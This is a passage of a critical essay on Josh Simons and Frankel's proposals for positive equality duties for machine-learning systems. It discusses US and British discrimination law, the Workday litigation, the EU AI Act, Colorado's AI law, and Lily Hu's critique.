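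Thomas Nachbar, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends current law more directly in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*. He points out that employers could never see exactly how their managers reasoned either, so courts made employers justify their practices or pay damages. He thinks the threat of damages will also make companies able to explain their software, provided that nobody can escape liability by blaming the software.

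Nachbar's advice on repairs is based on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. Nachbar reads the case narrowly, since the candidates had already studied for the exam and taken it. He separates the decision to reject an old method from the decision to adopt a new one. The job platform could scrap its click model because of its effect on women. It would then have to design the replacement to serve its business, not to reach a particular balance of the sexes, though it could hope for that result.

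Nachbar admits that this might sound like asking companies to keep trying blindly for balance, and that nobody knows how many models a company could reject before a court saw the rejections as a way of balancing. He also says the law has largely ruled out explicit correction by race. He and Simons mostly agree about what the law forbids but disagree about whether it should. Nachbar fears that once programmers write a racial adjustment into code, it will stay there out of inertia, with no obvious moment to remove it. Simons can't dismiss this, since he too thinks designers' choices can easily escape public notice.

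Other scholars think the law already permits more. Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that employers may audit a model for racial bias and change it for future applicants, who have no right to the old method. Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that a model may sometimes use race to decide how much weight to give other information. Stable housing, for instance, might predict good behaviour better for white defendants than for black ones. If they are right, the platform's lawyers should have told it that it could measure the gap, scrap the model and perhaps train a new one that includes gender, but that it should not reserve places. Simons would then be left with the weaker claim that the law discourages repairs by making them risky. A cautious company may still decide to do nothing if it is unlikely to lose a disparate-impact case.

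### British law

Simons and Frankel note that British courts have narrowed the law less than American ones. They quote Lady Hale's judgment in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where she said the rule against indirect discrimination was aimed at "hidden barriers which are not easy to anticipate or to spot". Civil servants had challenged a promotion test that ethnic minority and older candidates passed at much lower rates, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the civil servants did not have to explain why the test put their group at a disadvantage.

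Britain's rule against indirect discrimination helps anyone challenging a model, because she does not have to identify the proxy responsible. The defendant must then show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, which lets a tribunal weigh the harm against the benefit. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness ran job advertisements on Facebook in Britain and found that 96% of the people shown the one for mechanics were men, while 95% of those shown the one for nursery nurses were women. Under similar rules, France's equality body concluded in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was indirect sex discrimination. Simons's diagnosis therefore applies mainly to the United States. But British law also prohibits favouring the disadvantaged group outside narrow exceptions, so a London lawyer might refuse to reserve places too.

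### American law since 2022

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The decision doesn't cover advertising or hiring models, but its reasoning is strongly anti-classification. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." This supports Simons's account of where the courts were heading and makes it riskier to rely on Hellman's argument. It weakens Kim's argument less, because the Court did not prohibit neutral changes that an institution makes partly to include more people. In 2024, the Court declined to hear a challenge to such changes at a Virginia school.

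The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the Education Department had done the same for schools. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule at the health department. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

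The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, arguing that they exceed its powers and in effect make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Simons and Frankel had warned in 2022 that anti-classification might "slowly suffocate" anti-subordination. The commission's argument is a clear example because it treats attempts to avoid unequal results as the real discrimination.

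Lenders have also lost official guidance on positive measures. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had withdrawn a 2020 advisory on credit programmes for underserved communities. The bureau had already rolled back its fair-lending rules, and civil rights groups are challenging that rollback in court.

Agencies can't repeal the disparate impact rule, though, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He says he was turned down for more than 100 positions at companies that used Workday's software, often within minutes of applying, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

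Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. These rulings count against Simons's argument because they suggest that existing law can cover both software suppliers and the use of apparently neutral data.

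But nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that Workday asked the judge in November to break up that group, arguing that there is no evidence its tools ever scored most of its members. Workday also says that employers made the decisions, and that applicants describe the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

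Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over does not include applicants' ages. This bears directly on Simons's argument, because claimants can't prove a disparity between groups if nobody recorded who belonged to which group. A company that leaves protected characteristics out of its data may therefore also be leaving out the evidence against it.

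## What does he propose instead, and would it work?

Simons would make institutions collect the kind of evidence that is missing from the Workday case. Banks, employers and platforms would have to measure how their systems affect different groups, compare possible designs, and take reasonable steps to narrow the gaps they find. He justifies this duty with a theory of democracy, which he also uses to decide which institutions the duty should cover and which gaps matter.

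### Political equality

For Simons, political equality requires more than equal votes. He and Frankel want citizens to take part in public life as equals and to be able to look one another in the eye, whatever their race or wealth.

They take this wider idea from Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard. Allen thinks recent philosophy has given too much priority to negative liberties, which protect people from interference, over positive ones, which let them act together. Freedom of association is both, because it stops a government from breaking up a meeting and lets the people there build enough support to challenge the government. Allen also argues that social and economic injustice can erode political equality even when the law gives everyone the same access to the ballot.

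Simons and Frankel apply this to the job platform. Women who never hear about better-paid work earn less and may get worse health cover. In the imagined city, these burdens compound until women vote less and spend less time on politics, and local decisions then go against them. So the platform's owner should make reasonable efforts to narrow the gap in who sees the advertisements.

Each step is plausible, but the example fits the United States badly. American women earn less than men on average, yet they have voted at higher rates than men in every presidential election since 1980. A regulator who looked only at turnout would conclude that the pay gap does no political harm. Simons could point to other measures, such as women's share of seats in Congress, which is under a third. But then the regulator's conclusion depends heavily on which measure it picks, and a single company can hardly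 trace its own contribution to any of them. Simons and Frankel say institutions must act when an inequality is "clearly linked" to differences in political agency, but read strictly, that test would excuse almost every institution.

### Housing, wedding cakes and geography

A baker who refuses to make wedding cakes for gay couples wrongs them, and Simons and Frankel think the law should deal with it. But they don't think the refusal obviously threatens anyone's standing as a citizen. Housing discrimination does, because it can limit people's economic opportunities, depress turnout and make it easier to draw electoral districts along racial lines.

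They borrow the idea of basic interests from the political theorist Ian Shapiro to judge how much an institution matters. These are interests in the security, nutrition, health and education that people need to live as normal adults in a democracy. The more an institution controls access to such things, the stricter its duties should be, whether it is public or private. A mortgage lender would have strict duties, and so might a social media company that decides who sees housing advertisements, but a website that recommends sofas might not.

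This is a reasonable way to separate a lender from a cinema, but the wedding cake is a poor example. In 1960 black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to leave. No one has a basic interest in buying a particular sandwich, but segregated lunch counters were an important part of how white Southerners kept black citizens in an inferior position. Refusing to sell a couple a cake is closer to that kind of segregation than Simons and Frankel allow, especially since they care about citizens looking one another in the eye. The law would still cover the baker, because Simons and Frankel would keep the ordinary ban on disparate treatment. But their ranking could miss harms made up of many small refusals, none of which looks serious by itself.

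They also compare race with geography. Race is a "crude proxy for disadvantage", since not every black American is disadvantaged, but American institutions have excluded people by race for so long that race remains a useful guide. Geography gets less attention, although people born in poor districts often have worse schools, worse healthcare and less access to capital. If location keeps people out of decent housing, a housing provider might justifiably use location to help them. The justification covers only the disadvantaged group, so men cannot claim the measures that a history of disadvantage justifies for women.

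British equality law mostly leaves out this kind of disadvantage. The Institute for the Future of Work noted in 2020 that the Equality Act did not protect people from discrimination on socio-economic grounds, and that a section requiring public bodies to consider such inequality was in force only in Scotland. Wales adopted it in 2021.

### From three options to an AI Equality Act

Simons first campaigned for a new statute in Britain. In 2020 he and Helen Mountfield, the barrister who chaired the equality task force on which he sat, called for an Accountability for Algorithms Act. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, the central idea was a duty on companies to evaluate adverse impacts on equality in advance and take reasonable steps to stop them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* records that the task force had given up on voluntary principles, which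 it said did not lead to practical action.

*Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* describes three policies. The status quo would make the job platform ignore sex. The industry-led option would at most permit the platform to narrow the gap between men and women, so a company that profits from the gap could leave it alone. Only the government-led option adds a duty to consider how to make outcomes more equal.

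Simons and Frankel develop the last option into "positive equality duties". Public agencies, and private companies in sectors the law would define, would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to consider how best to advance equality. They would write equality impact assessments before using a model and keep evaluating the model afterwards. Large lenders and technology companies might have to send their assessments to a regulator, while a start-up might only have to complete one a year and keep it on file. The regulator could be an existing body, such as the US housing department, or a new AI Platform Agency. Simons and Frankel compare the duty to environmental rules for carmakers, who must limit pollution whether or not anyone can prove that a particular car made them ill.

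Simons and Frankel would have courts presume that a company had not discriminated if it used a protected characteristic as part of reasonable efforts to meet its duty and had a "strong basis in evidence" that this would reduce inequality. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Ricci*, where it asked whether New Haven had good reason to fear losing a disparate-impact suit. Simons and Frankel would instead ask for evidence that the measure works.

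In the book this becomes the AI Equality Act, which would cover all institutions that use predictive tools. Simons also wants "forms of participatory decision-making every step of the way" (quoted in Boston Review), so that experts and officials do not decide the aims of these systems alone. He and Ghosh had earlier proposed regulating Facebook and Google as public utilities. He now goes further and suggests "democratic utilities" that citizens would help to design and govern.

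Simons and Frankel would narrow the ban on discrimination to disparate treatment and handle other inequalities through the positive duty, which regulators would oversee. This is the riskiest part of the plan, though it has attracted less attention. But Derek Mobley and the workers in *Griggs* could sue even without an agency's support. The Federal Trade Commission, which Simons and Frankel list as a possible enforcer, gave up disparate-impact cases altogether in 2026. If regulators don't enforce the duty, victims of indirect discrimination could have less protection than they do now. Simons could fix this by also letting individuals sue over breaches of the duty, which nothing in his theory seems to rule out.

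### A lender under the duty

Suppose a large American mortgage lender has 8,000 white applicants and 2,000 black ones. It controls access to housing, so it would have to complete a full assessment. Federal law already makes most mortgage lenders record applicants' race, so this lender can measure the gap. (A British bank often could not. Simons and Frankel mention a proposal by Michael Veale and Reuben Binns that outside organisations hold such data for smaller firms.)

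The lender's developers then compare three designs. The numbers are invented.

| Design | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 5,600 (70%) | 900 (45%) | 130 |
| Add records of rent payments | 5,600 (70%) | 1,040 (52%) | 133 |
| Add rent records and lower the cut-off for black applicants | 5,600 (70%) | 1,200 (60%) | 149 |

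Rent records help reliable tenants who have never had much credit. With them, the lender makes 140 more loans and its default rate stays at 2%. If it refused to use them, it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps. A rejected applicant could ask for the same change today as a less discriminatory alternative, but she would have to discover it herself after losing her house purchase, whereas the duty requires the lender to look for it first.

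The lower cut-off is a harder decision. It adds 160 borrowers, of whom 16 will default. A white applicant whose score would have been good enough for a black applicant might sue, and the lender would rely on the presumption. It would need evidence that the policy reduces inequality, which means following borrowers for years, because people who default may lose both their homes and their credit ratings. Lydia Liu and colleagues, whom the 2021 paper cites, showed in 2018 that lending more freely to a disadvantaged group can leave that group worse off if too many borrowers default. Political equality gives the lender a reason to care about both the 144 families who keep their homes and the 16 who don't, but it provides no way to weigh the benefit to some against the harm to others.

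Finally, the lender sends the regulator its assessment, monitors the results and revises the model. Whether the lender has to change anything depends on the wording of the statute. A duty to "consider how best to advance equality" would let it study all three designs and keep the first. Simons and Frankel also speak of reasonable measures to "address disparities", and in his book Simons wants institutions to show reasonable efforts not to compound inequality and, in some contexts, to reduce it. Only a duty with this stronger wording would make the lender add the rent records.

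American courts would probably not accept the presumption for race. Congress can amend statutes, but it cannot override the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. After the Harvard ruling, a law that approved separate racial cut-offs would be unlikely to survive. Courts apply a somewhat looser test to laws that distinguish by sex, so the owner of the job platform would have a better chance. Britain's Parliament could pass the law without facing this constitutional obstacle.

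### Lily Hu's critique

Lily Hu, a philosopher at Yale, reviewed the book for Boston Review. She agrees with Simons that the public should decide what institutions are for, but thinks he often compares the wrong things. He presents a choice among machine learning models with different values built in, whereas Hu would have the public choose among whole systems, some with algorithms and some without.

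This is why the idealised caseworker in Simons's discussion of the Allegheny tool matters so much to Hu. If he assumes that the person the tool displaces is kind and well informed, he exempts the old system from the political scrutiny he demands for the new one. Replacing bad caseworkers with good ones would not be enough either. If a child welfare agency has unjust aims and great power over poor families, kind staff and a carefully built model will both serve those aims. Hu also sees a general difficulty for political theory. An algorithm does nothing by itself, so a theorist has to look at how a particular agency uses it, but any description of the agency already includes contestable assumptions about what the agency does.

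Research on Allegheny and similar tools suggests that she is right about the comparison, though Simons's caseworker is not entirely unrealistic. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that if Allegheny had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 when workers made the final decisions. But Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county and found that giving workers the scores reduced both injuries to children and racial disparities in the agency's scrutiny of families. In both places the combination of worker and algorithm mattered more than either part. Neither result resolves the complaint of the defence lawyer Robin Frank, who told Burke, in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, that she now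 worries about fighting something she cannot see.

Simons gives part of the answer himself. He writes that democratic governance could ensure that algorithmic tools "empower experienced staff and promote social equality", and that the public must argue about what institutions are for and what responsibilities they have. Hu quotes both passages and thinks his argument is stronger there. But she doesn't point out that the criticism also applies to his statute. If the AI Equality Act covers only institutions that use predictive tools, Allegheny County could escape it by scrapping its tool and returning to unaided judgment, however unequal the results. Simons should attach the duty to important decisions, whatever method an institution uses to make them.

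Simons says that a process for examining and revising values matters more than which values a tool serves at a given moment. Hu's other main objection is that people must first win enough power to live by the values they choose, and that a profit-driven economy is probably the main obstacle. She thinks he passes over this obstacle too quickly when he says the concern should be "how best to prioritize democracy over capitalism". He suggests some ways to do this, including citizens' assemblies and barriers between digital infrastructure and advertising revenue, but she doubts that they are enough.

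Klikauer makes a similar complaint from further left. He admires the book and likes the idea of treating internet companies as utilities, but he mocks the liberal hope that regulating corporations will fix everything, and says Simons never fully delivers the political theory he promises in his introduction. Stone is more favourable in *The Political Philosophy of Machine Learning for the Here and Now* (2025), which compares the book with Mathias Risse's *Political Theory of the Digital Age*. Risse covers far more topics, but Stone prefers Simons's method for anyone who wants philosophy to guide policy, because Simons keeps to particular kinds of algorithm and attends to their legal, economic and technical details.

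### Britain's equality duty

The closest working model for his proposal is Britain's public sector equality duty, in force since 2011. It requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Simons and Frankel say their duties could build on it, though they would extend it significantly, above all to private companies. A government-commissioned review concluded in 2013 that it was too early to judge the duty's impact, but later disputes over software show more clearly what it can do.

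In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data did not excuse the police. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software and found no significant difference between groups at the threshold settings the police used, but worse results for black people at lower settings. So the duty led to testing, which gave the police a reason to choose their threshold carefully.

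Another police system, which uses facial recognition to search a national database of custody photographs, has a worse record. After tests found racial bias, police leaders raised the threshold for a match in 2024, and the share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. *The Guardian* reported in 2025 that the leaders had reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads. At the lower setting, false matches were far more common for black and Asian people than for white people. The police knew about the bias and were subject to the duty throughout.

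Critics on the right think the duty does too much. In a publication by the Prosperity Institute, a British think tank, Lord Sewell says public bodies could not work out what the duty required and hired activist consultants to tell them. He blames this for serious harm in several towns but doesn't show how it caused the harm. He has still identified a real weakness, since an institution that hires someone to write its assessment can avoid thinking about the question.

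New York City's experience suggests that companies may not even write one. Since 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to publish a bias audit. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Employers could decide whether their software was important enough to be covered by the law, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it.

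### Europe and Colorado

Equinet (2022), the network of European equality bodies, proposed something very like Simons's scheme. It asked the EU to impose enforceable equality duties on all developers and users of AI, with equality impact assessments before and after a system goes into use. The AI Act of 2024 requires less. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the risks to fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. They must say who might be harmed and what they would do about it, but they don't have to compare designs or reduce inequality.

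The mortgage lender would therefore have to write an assessment. The Act also classes software that targets job advertisements as high-risk, but the job platform would have to write an assessment only if it provided a public service. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for such systems, including the lender's, from August 2026 to December 2027.

The Act is closer to Simons on data. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, and must delete it afterwards. The 2026 agreement extends this permission to more systems and to the organisations that use them. The permission does not settle whether a lender may use the information to treat people differently. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) explains that many technical fixes look like unequal treatment unless a court accepts them as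 justified positive action, and that the EU's Court of Justice has been particularly strict about quotas. The paper argues that this framing wrongly assumes the original algorithm was neutral. Simons would agree, but European judges have not yet adopted that view.

In the United States, Colorado came closest to enacting Simons's proposal. Its 2024 law required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as loans and jobs, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to complete yearly impact assessments. The law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This exemption was a small version of Simons's presumption. After heavy lobbying by technology companies, legislators delayed the law until June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that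 the exemption was unconstitutional discrimination.

In May 2026, before the law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law requires companies to tell people when they use such software, explain adverse decisions and offer human review, but it drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. In effect, the state chose the protections Narayanan favours over those Simons favours. The change is also the best evidence for Hu's claim that Simons underestimates the economic obstacles, because companies got rid of the duty without having to win the argument about equality.

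### Who decides which inequalities count?

Simons and Frankel leave it to public debate which inequalities threaten political equality. But a lender needs to know which groups to put in its assessment, so somebody has to list them. If legislators write the list, the groups the duty exists to protect will find it hardest to get onto it, because they have the least political power. If a regulator writes it, the next government can appoint a different regulator, who could change it.

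Simons proposes that citizens participate in designing systems and revising their aims over time. That could help a poor district that no statute mentions, but it would do little against a majority that sincerely believes any use of race is wrong, as many American voters and judges do. Simons writes that political equality is "political all the way down", so he can't easily tell that majority it has broken the rules. He could argue that democracy depends on some protections for minorities, and that ordinary politics must therefore not be able to override them. That would make his position more secure, but it would also return some final decisions to judges.

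He had little time to pursue any of this in government. While he was a backbencher, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which loosened the limits on significant decisions made entirely by software, in exchange for rights to an explanation and human review. The government did not introduce an AI Equality Act during his subsequent time as a minister, which lasted less than six months. His digital identity scheme would have been a good test of his principles, because ministers had planned to make digital ID compulsory for proving the right to work, and few systems would have had more control over a basic interest. The government dropped the compulsion in January 2026, and Simons resigned before the scheme reached Parliament.
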